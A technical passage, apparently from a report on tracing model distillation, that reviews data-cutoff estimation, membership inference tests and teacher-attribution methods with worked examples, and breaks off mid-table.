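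Faulty deduplication made this worse, because software meant to remove repeated text misses copies with trivial differences. The developers of one Falcon model excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the data still contained two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty from other sites, which differed only in their reference numbers. Old versions of an article can therefore appear many times, while the newest appears once.

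The Pile avoided this because its compilers deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested versions of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

Ruling out web contamination therefore requires the date of the last page collected, not the effective cutoff, which marks where a model's familiarity peaks. RedPajama's crawls ran to January 2023, so they could have included some of ChatGPT's text. Anyone who treated 2019 as the end of the data would have wrongly ruled that out. The same faults in deduplication could also leave many copies of a chatbot's stock sentences in the data, if enough sites had copied them with small changes.

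### Estimating a cutoff through chat

Measuring perplexity requires token probabilities, but the test in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) needs only chat access. The researchers had DeepSeek V3-0324 write about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven a week, about facts that nobody could have known beforehand. The same DeepSeek model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators.

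A model's scores should drop sharply where its training data ends. To find the drops, the researchers used an algorithm that divides the timeline into periods and minimises

misfit within the periods + β × number of breaks

The misfit is low when the scores within each period are close to that period's average. The penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a break for every chance fluctuation.

| Model | Company's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
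|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | Not disclosed | September 2023 | September 2023, July 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Not disclosed | July 2024 | July 2024 |

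Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor method. The detected dates are better, but they need careful interpretation when a model has more than one. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several drops may correspond to several training stages. That may be right for some models, but at least eleven models from nine companies have their first drop in the second half of February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same fortnight, so a change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the amount of web text about the events, seems a more likely cause.

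The result for gpt-oss-120b shows a more serious risk, because the test missed about ten months of training data if OpenAI's stated cutoff is right. The model answered many questions badly even for the period where it scored highest, so a small amount of later text might not have raised its scores enough to detect. Pęzik and colleagues describe their estimates as the earliest probable cutoff, but an investigator needs the latest possible cutoff to exclude web contamination.

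Fine-tuning can also hide a model's knowledge of later events, because developers train models not to answer questions about events after a certain date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case in GPT-4o. The model's answers normally denied any knowledge of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. The two governments' plans for the meeting had been in the news in October, so the date may have been a guess, and the researchers do not treat this as proof.

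The benchmark gives some support to the argument from style for R1-0528. The model's knowledge of the news falls off in July 2024, at almost the same point as V3-0324's, although DeepSeek released both in spring 2025. Training on a large new crawl should have moved the drop later. Newer web text is therefore less likely to have pushed R1-0528's wording towards Gemini's, though the benchmark could have missed a small selection of recent pages.

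### When the last crawl is uncertain

The release date is the only safe limit on when a model's training data ends. As Paleka and colleagues point out, the data cutoff of a model with downloadable weights can't be later than its release, since the weights don't change afterwards. For a stated cutoff, they suggest allowing a margin of a few months. But stated cutoffs have been getting closer to release dates, so the margin may extend to the release. In that case, there may be no period before the release when the teacher existed but the crawl had certainly ended.

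An uncertain date can still count as evidence. Let q be the probability that the last crawl ended before the teacher's text appeared online. Web contamination could have produced the trait only in the remaining 1 − q of cases, so the likelihood ratio for distillation against web contamination becomes

new ratio = old ratio / (1 − q)

Suppose style alone gives a ratio of 3 for distillation against web contamination. The ratio rises to 30 if the investigator is 90% sure of the dates, but only to 6 if the investigator is 50% sure. The ratio for distillation against a public dataset does not change, because the date the crawl ended doesn't limit when a developer could download a file.

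Developers can also add fresh web text after the main crawl, such as in mid-training. They may also state a cutoff that covers only pre-training, then collect users' preferences for months afterwards. The relevant date is when web text last entered training at any stage. A late addition can matter more than its size suggests if the developer gives it extra weight, as Moonshot said it did with recent coding text for Kimi K2.5.

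Search tools cause a different error, because a model that can search the web may repeat a teacher's phrase from a page it has just retrieved without having trained on the phrase. Hidden instructions can similarly distort tests of knowledge. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Testers should therefore turn search off and leave the system prompt empty.

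Search can also affect training, because a developer that teaches a model to use a search engine may train it on records that include the retrieved pages. The model would then learn from recent web text during post-training, and the result could look like distillation.

### Other practices that changed in the same years

Some investigators compare many models instead of dating one. If models trained after a certain date share a trait that older models lack, the cause may be the AI text that spread across the web in the meantime, or it may be something else developers changed in those years.

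Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much one such change can matter. They divided 56 base models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it. They chose that month because developers' reports from about then begin to mention instruction data in pre-training, or web text rewritten as questions and answers. They then fitted each model's accuracy A on a benchmark to

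A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the amount below which a model only guesses, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. The advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

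The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to half a percentage point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the advantage had apparently come from earlier training on similar tasks. Fine-tuning only some of the older models recreated a gap of similar size.

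Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. They did have an advantage when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one.

Someone making a before-and-after comparison could easily have attributed those 19 points to chatbot text on the web, or to widespread distillation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not rule out a contribution from AI text, since a chatbot may have written some of the practice material that newer models had seen. But their result means that a date alone can't identify the cause. Anyone comparing LLaMA 1's blunt refusals with the more polished ones of later base models faces the same difficulty. Control models need to match the subject model in training practice as well as age,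 or all the models need the same extra training before they are compared.

### A base model older than the suspected teacher

DeepSeek used dates to test the suspicion that R1 learned its reasoning from OpenAI's o1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base, R1's base model, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. After training V3-Base on these pages, they trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. A sceptic could argue that the reinforcement learning only brought out reasoning that V3-Base had already absorbed from o1.

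The team therefore repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics version of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Alibaba released it in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released o1. After about 10,000 training steps, DeepSeek's version solved 22.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Alibaba's assistant version of Qwen2-Math-7B solved 7.9%, and GPT-4o solved 9.3%. On the 2025 competition, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba trained the base model, DeepSeek's version solved 18.1% and Alibaba's solved 4.6%.

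The base model can't have learned from o1's published answers, which rules out the claim that reinforcement learning can produce a gain of this size only when o1's text is in the pre-training data.

The dates exclude o1 as a source of the base model's skill, but not GPT-4. The control therefore excludes less than Guo and colleagues suggest when they describe the base model as free of any "reasoning trajectory data". By August 2024, ChatGPT had been out for 21 months, and chatbots released before o1 also wrote step-by-step solutions. Alibaba reports that it included instruction data in Qwen2's pre-training.

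Another result in the same paper makes this gap matter more. In early experiments, reinforcement learning on a different model with seven billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The team blamed the model's small size, but Qwen2-Math-7B is just as small and did improve. Its mathematical training probably made the difference, and nobody outside Alibaba knows how much of the training text a chatbot had written.

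The control also can't show what happened to R1 itself. V3-Base is a far larger model, and the version of it trained only by reinforcement learning reached 77.9% on the 2024 competition. A smaller gain without o1's text doesn't establish that DeepSeek achieved the larger one without it. The control also doesn't test the examples that DeepSeek later used to fine-tune R1, and distillation would normally take place at that stage.

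A base model trained only on text from before November 2022, such as Pythia, could not have learned from ChatGPT or any later chatbot. But such models are so weak at mathematics that if reinforcement learning failed to improve them, that weakness could be the reason.

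## Testing whether particular texts were in the training data

A membership test gives more direct evidence that a developer trained on a teacher's answers than a similar style or compatible dates do. The investigator takes specific answers the teacher generated and measures whether the subject model predicts them better than comparable answers it can't have been trained on. Most versions need token probabilities, so they work best on models with downloadable weights.

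### How a membership test works

1. Choose the suspect texts. For a suspected prompt and answer, put the prompt first and score only the answer's tokens, since these are what distillation makes more probable.
2. Collect comparison texts that the model can't have seen but that match the suspect texts in source, topic, date and length.
3. Compute the same score for every text in both groups.
4. Set a threshold using only the comparison texts. To allow 1% false positives among 1,000 of them, place it so that ten look as if they were in the training data.
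5. Apply the threshold to the suspect texts, and report the share it flags together with the false-positive rate.

The simplest score is the loss. For a text x with n tokens,

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A low loss may mean only that the text is easy to predict. One correction divides the loss by the size of the text, in bits, after compression with the standard program zlib:

L(x) / zlib(x)

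Repetitive text compresses to few bits, which raises its score and offsets its low loss.

Another correction is Min-K% probability, introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). It ignores the easy tokens and averages over S, the k% of tokens that the model found least likely:

Min-K%(x) = −(1/|S|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), for t in S

The reasoning is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer. For all three scores, a lower value means the text is more likely to have been in the training data.

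The two texts below are invented and have five tokens each. Setting k to 40 puts two tokens in S. The compressed sizes are assumed.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.02 |
| −log p | 0.69, 0.69, 0.92, 0.92, 1.20 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.22, 3.91 |
| Loss | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Compressed size | 260 bits | 210 bits |
| Loss divided by size | 0.0034 | 0.0042 |
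| Min-40% | 1.06 | 2.07 |

The loss barely separates the two texts. Min-K% strongly favours A as the training text, because B's four easily predicted tokens no longer offset the one the model gave a 2% probability.

### Near-chance results on pre-training data

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five such tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. The compilers of Pythia's training set, the Pile, held back a test portion, which provided properly matched unseen text. The AUC (0.5 is guessing) stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. For the largest model, the AUC on Wikipedia articles was 0.516 for loss, 0.524 for the zlib score and 0.517 for Min-K%.

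One cause is that developers usually train a model on its pre-training data about once, so each text has little effect on the model. Another is that unseen text usually shares some wording with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia texts also occurred in the training data.

The tests are also sensitive to exact wording. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts from arXiv, a site for scientific papers, with words of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts, the loss test flagged 2.5% of the edited texts. This is a serious problem in a distillation case because a chatbot words its answer differently each time, so an investigator who asks the teacher the same question again will not get the text the developer collected.

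Earlier studies had reported much better results, mostly because their two groups of text came from different periods. WikiMIA, the benchmark released with Min-K%, takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted the same texts with a classifier that used only their words, without any language model. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 94.7% of the training texts, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership test. Similarly crude methods beat the published tests on all eight benchmarks they examined.

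Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, confirmed the problem by replacing WikiMIA's older texts with Wikipedia text of similar age that Pythia had never trained on. Min-K% still picked out the older group as training data, with an AUC of 0.7.

An investigator could easily repeat this mistake by comparing a teacher's answers from 2024 with answers from its 2026 version, since any difference in loss might only reflect changes in the teacher's writing. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds cleaner test sets using models with public training data and saved checkpoints. Each checkpoint was trained on the text used just before it was saved but not on the text used just after, and both come from the same training mixture.

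### Stronger tests

The poor results could have meant that the tests were too simple, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used LiRA, one of the strongest known methods, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. LiRA trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without, and checks which group's loss on that text is closer to that of the model being tested. Each attack used 128 reference models, and the models tested had between 10 million and about one billion parameters. With one pass over an ordinary amount of data, the AUC peaked at 0.699, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Nobody outside the developer could train 128 copies of a commercial model, so an ordinary investigator should expect to do worse.

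In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on a document once changes a model. They reran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, adding one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. They compared the result with Ai2's original run, which used the same data without the added documents.

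For documents that were new to the model and added to the training data once, training raised the average log-probability per token by 0.0221 more than it did for their partners, a difference of about 2% in each token's probability. The effect was real, since the added document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but the test detected only 3.8% of the added documents at a 1% false positive rate. The test's AUC was 0.767, compared with at most 0.566 for scores that used no reference model.

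Whether a flagged text was really in the training data also depends on m, the share of tested texts that were:

precision = (detection rate × m) / (detection rate × m + false-positive rate × (1 − m))

A test that detects 3.8% of training texts and wrongly flags 1% of other texts has a precision of 79% if half of the tested texts were in the training data. Precision falls to 17% if one in twenty were, and to less than 1% if one in 500 were. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that LiRA's precision falls substantially with realistic thresholds and shares of training texts. A single flagged answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer was in the training data, unless the investigator already had good reason to suspect that it was.

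### Why fine-tuning data is easier to detect

Texts are much easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. When Banaei and colleagues added arXiv papers several times, the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. At 1% false positives, they caught 6% of papers added once, 14% of those added twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. Each repeated group had only about 100 pairs, so its figure is rough. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC also rose, from 0.620 to 0.744.

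Developers often fine-tune on a small dataset for several passes, so distillation data can leave a much clearer trace than a web page used once in training. But a chatbot's stock refusal may appear on thousands of web pages, and this repetition can also make its trace somewhat clearer.

Recent exposure also makes a text easier to detect, because later training gradually overwrites what a model learned earlier. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents added early kept at most 21% of their initial effect, while those added near the end kept about 82%. But the late documents had a smaller initial effect, because the developers had gradually reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. By the end of the stage, the remaining effects of early and late documents were almost the same. Developers normally raise the learning rate again for fine-tuning, and little training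 follows, so recency should usually make fine-tuning data easier to detect.

Text from earlier training stages can also remain detectable. After Banaei and colleagues put their model through the full official post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained. If a developer had added a teacher's answers in mid-training, an investigator could still test the finished assistant for them, though probably only as a group rather than one by one.

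### Testing a whole collection

A distiller collects thousands of answers, so the investigator rarely needs to know whether any particular one was in the training data. Maini and colleagues propose dataset inference, which combines many weak signals into one test of the whole collection.

1. Assemble the suspect texts and a matched set that the developer can't have had. For a novelist, these could be the published chapters and unpublished drafts.
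2. Split each set into two halves, A and B.
3. Run 52 membership tests on the A halves, and fit a linear model that learns which tests separate suspect from unseen texts. The useful ones differ between, say, medical abstracts and web pages.
4. Use this model to give each text in the B halves a single score.
5. Compare the average scores of the two B halves with a t-test, which gives the probability (p) of so large a difference if the developer had used neither set.

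The split matters because a model with 52 inputs will always find some difference in the texts it was fitted to. On Pythia, the method detected all 20 parts of the Pile with p below 0.1, often far below, and gave no false positives when Pythia had seen neither set. A thousand texts were enough for every part, and about a hundred were enough for more than half. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) also found that membership tests succeed only when they pool many documents.

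Pooling works because chance differences between texts average out, while a consistent effect remains. If d is the average difference within matched pairs divided by its standard deviation, then the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection, at 5% false positives, is about

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² / d²

For documents added once to OLMo 2, d was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough, assuming a nearly perfect comparison model. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when their only reference was the checkpoint from the start of the stage.

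However, a systematic difference between the sets does not average out. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Neither set was in the model's training data, but the test identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. So when the sets are badly matched, a bigger collection increases the test's confidence but not its accuracy.

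The owner of a teacher model is better placed than the novelist, because the owner can use the version that wrote the suspect answers to generate as many new ones as needed.

Other methods work on services that withhold probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the subject model on part of the collection and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The output changes more if the model had already trained on the collection. This method requires a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) needs only the model's ordinary answers, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection, as a distiller who filtered the collection heavily might.

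### Detecting distillation from the questions alone

Outsiders seldom have the exact answers a distiller collected, but they may be able to guess the questions, since many developers draw on the same competitions and textbooks. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to tell from a question alone whether it had been in a model's distillation data. They were mainly concerned with developers who accidentally train on benchmark questions.

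Their method looks at the answer the subject model writes, because a distilled model tends to be almost certain of each token when it has trained on the question. The model always picks its most likely next token. With pᵢ as the probability of the i-th token it writes, and E as the number of tokens among the first 300 with a probability below 1, the score is

S = (1/E) Σ (1 − pᵢ)^0.6

If an answer had three tokens, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, the score would be about 0.11, which suggests the question was in the training data. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 would give about 0.37, which suggests the question was not in it.

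The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on three public collections of worked solutions. S1 has 1,000 solutions written by Gemini, S1.1 has 1,000 written by DeepSeek's R1, and LIMO has 817 examples. They trained each model on 80% of a collection for five passes and held out the remaining questions as unseen ones. The table gives the AUC.

| Model | S1 | LIMO | S1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
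| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.855 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.870 | 0.671 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.918 | 0.728 | 0.649 |

Ordinary membership tests on the wording of the questions had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57. At a 1% false positive rate, the new method detected 47% of the S1 questions with the largest model, but only 11% of the S1.1 questions. Most of the improvement came from examining the model's own answer, since the average probability of the answer's first 300 tokens alone gave an AUC of 0.903 on S1.

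These conditions were favourable, with five training passes over at most 800 examples and no later training. The scores may also be slightly too high, because 300 tokens was the length that worked best on the same three collections.

A larger problem for a distillation dispute is that the method does not identify the teacher. A model might be just as certain after training on the same questions with human-written solutions, but the experiment did not test this. Anyone can download S1, so even a perfect score on its questions would not show that the developer had queried Gemini.

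### Why unseen teacher text can look familiar

Membership tests tend to misclassify AI-written text as training data. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) tested GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Loss distinguished its Wikipedia training texts from unseen human-written ones with an AUC of 0.66. They then replaced each unseen text with another model's continuation of its first 30 tokens. The AUC fell to 0.20 for continuations by Llama 3.1 and 0.39 for those by GPT-3.5. An AUC of 0.20 means the test rated the AI-written text as more likely to be training data than the real training text in about 80% of comparisons, although GPT-Neo is older than both models and can't have trained on their output.

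Language models write by choosing likely tokens, and they largely agree on which tokens are likely. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* that, with enough data, the same statistic is the best possible one for detecting both training data and AI-written text.

The zlib score had an AUC of 0.75 for the Llama 3.1 continuations but only 0.62 for human-written text, so it probably seemed to be an exception because AI authorship shifted it in the opposite direction. A test that treats AI-written text as unseen could miss real distillation data.

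*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag unseen samples that closely resemble a training sample. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on other papers raised the log-probability of left-out arXiv papers by 0.0421 per token. Adding a particular paper once raised its log-probability by only a further 0.0232 per token.

A model that has picked up ChatGPT's style from the web will also assign high probability to new ChatGPT answers. Comparing the teacher's answers with human writing therefore can't show whether the model was trained on those exact answers or only learned the style. The comparison texts need to be answers from the same version of the same teacher that the model wasn't trained on.

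### Published and unpublished answers

Even a perfect membership test would show only that the model had trained on a text, not how the text got into the training data. If a ChatGPT answer is also on a public forum, finding it in the training data is about equally likely under distillation and web contamination, so it does little to distinguish them.

Answers that nobody ever published are much more informative, because a crawl can't have supplied them. The teacher's owner can take two groups of past answers, one that users posted online before the subject model's data cutoff and one that went only to a suspected account. For each original answer y, it has the same version of the teacher answer the same prompt again, with the same settings, and keeps the new answer y′ private. The gap is

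g = L(y′) − L(y)

where L is the subject model's loss on the answer. A positive gap means that the original is more familiar. Both answers have the same author and subject, so a general liking for the teacher's style should cancel out on average.

| Average gap for published answers | Average gap for unpublished answers | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | About zero | Web text or a public dataset |
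| About zero | Positive | Private collection from the teacher |
| Positive | Positive | Private collection, perhaps with web text as well |
| About zero | About zero | No detectable training on these answers |

Suppose the originals have the lower loss for 52 of 100 published answers and 65 of 100 unpublished ones. If the model had trained on neither group, each original would have about an even chance of having the lower loss. A count of 52 would then be unsurprising, but a count of 65 or more would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

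That probability is valuable because most membership tests can't provide one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that a test's false-positive rate normally can't be known, because measuring it would require retraining the model without the disputed text. They except text that its owner chose at random from a set of alternatives, because a model that never saw the choice can't systematically favour it. Owners can also add this randomness by marking the text. A chatbot's ordinary answers may qualify, since it draws each one at random from the many it could have given. But the owner has to test every logged answer or a random sample of them, not just the ones that look promising.

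The published group is less reliable. People post answers they find funny or surprising, so the group is not a random sample. Zhang, Das and colleagues also point out that publishing a text influences what other people write. A famous answer may test as familiar because the model was trained on quotations and paraphrases of it, even if the crawl missed the original page, though that influence would still come from the web.

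Leaked answers would invalidate the unpublished group. A customer may have posted some of them, so the owner should search public crawls for their wording and remove any matches. If a positive gap remains, it would be strong evidence that an ordinary crawl wasn't the only source. It still wouldn't show who collected the answers, because the account that received them could belong to a data contractor or to an annotator who pasted the chatbot's answers into a training example.

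If neither group has a positive gap, that is only weak evidence against distillation, because the developer may have used other accounts or paraphrased the answers before training.

Outsiders can usually do only half of this comparison. They can test whether a model shows more signs of having been trained on publicly shared chats than on new answers to the same prompts, but they would need the teacher's records to test private answers that the developer might have collected.

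## Comparing a model with its own earlier version

An outsider without the teacher's records can still send the teacher new questions. The subject model can't have trained on the new answers, but if it trained on other answers from the same teacher, it should predict the new ones better than it did before, because it has learned how that teacher writes. This spillover causes errors in an ordinary membership test. In July 2026, Rawat and colleagues published a method that uses it as the signal. They measure how much better the subject model predicts each candidate teacher's answers than its earlier version does.

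### How the score works

1. Choose an earlier version of the subject model as the reference model, ideally one that had no exposure to any candidate teacher.
2. Take about 200 prompts from a public dataset to stand in for the distiller's prompts, which outsiders don't know. Rawat and colleagues used two sets made up largely of mathematical problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 and s1.
3. Send the prompts to every candidate teacher and keep the first 2,048 tokens of each answer, including any visible reasoning.
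4. Measure the loss on each answer, given its prompt, under the reference model R and the subject model S.
5. Subtract one from the other, and average the result over all of a teacher's answers:

score = L_R(y) − L_S(y)

The candidate with the highest average is the most likely teacher. The method needs token probabilities from both versions of the subject model but only text from the teachers, so closed models such as Claude and o1 can be candidates.

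The average losses below are invented.

| Candidate | Loss under the earlier version | Loss under the subject model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The subject model has its lowest loss on B's answers, so a test that used only that loss would point to B. But the earlier version also had low loss on B's answers. Loss on A's answers fell a lot between the two versions, so the score points to A.

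Some candidate always comes first, even if the subject model learned from none of them. To decide whether there was any distillation at all, Rawat and colleagues look at the margin δ between the top two candidates, here 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. They compare it with a threshold τ, which they set using models whose history they know:

t = (δ − τ) / (s / √N)

N is the number of prompts, and s is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference between the top two scores. With τ = 0.067, s = 0.30 and N = 200, t is 0.053 / 0.021, or about 2.5. A margin that far above the threshold would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. Multiplying this by two, the number of rivals, accounts for the leader being the best of three candidates and gives about 1.3%.

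They declare distillation only if both prompt sets give a corrected figure below 5% and the same teacher. They test the margin against τ rather than zero because, with 200 prompts, even a negligible margin can differ significantly from zero in a model that nobody distilled.

### Results with known teachers

To create cases where the teacher was known, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models (Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Gemma 3 4B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B or OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Doing this with both prompt sets gave 24 students, and they kept the 19 that improved at mathematics. They tested each student on the prompt set it had not trained on, and added Gemma 3 27B to the candidate teachers as a decoy.

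The table gives the share of students for which each method named the right teacher. Guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Taught by Llama 3.3 70B | Taught by Qwen3 8B | Taught by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of word sequences | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Subject model's loss | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 100% | 0% | 0% |
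| Fall in loss from the reference model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simpler methods' success with Llama's students is weak evidence that they can identify a teacher, because a method that always picked Llama would also score 100%, 0% and 0% across the three teachers. Only the comparison with an earlier version worked for all three. It also identified the right teacher for all 19 students when the investigators used programming prompts instead of mathematics prompts.

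The team saved copies of a small Qwen2.5 student after every 16 training examples, and after 32 examples the method already identified the right teacher, whichever of the three it was. Even a slight shift towards one teacher was detectable because the reference model was the student's own starting point, so nothing but this training had changed. Developers change far more than that between two releases, and those other changes would almost certainly hide the effect of 32 examples.

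The teacher was harder to identify when it had been given unusual instructions. The OpenMathInstruct-2 prompt template substantially changes how Llama writes. When Rawat and colleagues used it to collect Llama's answers for distillation but left it out of the test, the method identified the right teacher for two of four students. When they first showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers, the method was right for three.

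The team then tested the method on seven models that others had distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Six came from DeepSeek, and academic researchers trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's solutions. The reference for each model was again the one it started from. The method picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven models, on both prompt sets.

When the investigators scored R1's final answers without the reasoning before them, the test failed to pick R1 for any of the students. R1 wrote about 5,100 words per s1 prompt, and only 284 were in the final answer, so this version of the test left out most of what the students had learned to imitate.

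This seriously limits the method in disputes over companies that hide their models' reasoning. It probably matters most when the distiller saw reasoning that the investigator can't. If the distiller saw only final answers or summaries, the investigator can collect the same kind of text. The students taught by Llama 3.3 had learned from ordinary answers without a separate reasoning trace, and the method identified their teacher every time.

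### From naming a teacher to detecting distillation

Deciding whether a model was distilled from any of the candidates was much harder than picking the right one. Rawat and colleagues tested each student with its true teacher on the list and again with that teacher removed, so that the correct answer was "none of these". They did this with two prompt sets, for a total of four decisions per student.

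| Test | Correct decisions | True teacher detected | False detection after removing the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own students, threshold fitted to the same students | 65 of 76 (85.5%) | – | – |
| Real models, same threshold | 15 of 28 (53.6%) | – | – |
| Their own students, each starting model left out of the fitting in turn | 63 of 76 (82.9%) | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Their own students, each teacher left out of the fitting in turn | 46 of 76 (60.5%) | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
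| Real models, each model left out of the fitting in turn | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The threshold of 0.067 worked for the team's own students but was barely better than chance on real models. It was probably too low, since refitting it on six of the real models raised it to 0.176 in the test of s1.1-32B, the only test for which the paper gives the refitted figure. That model was also the only real one whose teacher went undetected. R1 ranked first for it on both prompt sets, but the margin on one of them was 0.105, below the refitted threshold.

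The size of the margin depends mainly on the teacher. The method detected GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 8B, which write out long reasoning, in all twelve of their students. It detected Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning, in only one of seven. A threshold set on one kind of teacher can therefore be badly wrong for another, which is why the false detections appeared when a teacher was missing from the fitting. The 92.9% result for real models isn't evidence against this problem, because all seven of those models had the same teacher.

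*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, a paper by another group, reports worse results from re-testing the method. On 19 similar students trained on mathematics, the method detected the teacher for 11. After the true teacher was removed, it made 3 false detections with a threshold fitted to other starting models and 10 with one fitted to other teachers. On 19 students trained on conversation, it made 5 and 12 false detections, respectively. The paper promotes a rival method, SCOUT, but its results show the same weakness as the original ones.

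They also tried the method on the twelve descendants of DeepSeek's R1 distillations that they had used to test SCOUT. With the original pre-distillation model as the reference, it identified R1 for all twelve on mathematics prompts. On one set of conversational prompts it identified R1 for none of the twelve, and on another for only four. It also missed one of the two original distillations on one of those conversational sets and both on the other. The success with programming prompts therefore looks less general. An investigator should choose stand-in prompts close to what the suspected distiller was trying to teach.

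Every "none of these" case in these tests was a model distilled from a teacher missing from the list. None had learned chatbot prose from a newer web crawl, so the false-positive rate for web contamination is unknown.

### The test for o1 and o3

Rawat and colleagues also describe a separate test for OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which use unusually many characters outside ASCII, a basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. Bullet points and many mathematical signs fall outside it. The team saved each o1 answer in two forms. One kept the original characters, and the other replaced every non-ASCII character with a code, so that a bullet point became "\u2022". They scored both forms as before and took the difference:

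gap = score of the original form − score of the coded form

A positive gap means that the subject model prefers the original characters more strongly than the reference model does. This should happen if the subject model trained on o1's answers.

The researchers distilled four student models from o1, using its answers and the summaries of its reasoning that OpenAI provides. For comparison, they tested nine Llama and Gemma models that they did not expect to have learned from o1.

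| Subject model | Reference model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four students distilled from o1 | Each student's starting point | 0.057 to 0.073 |
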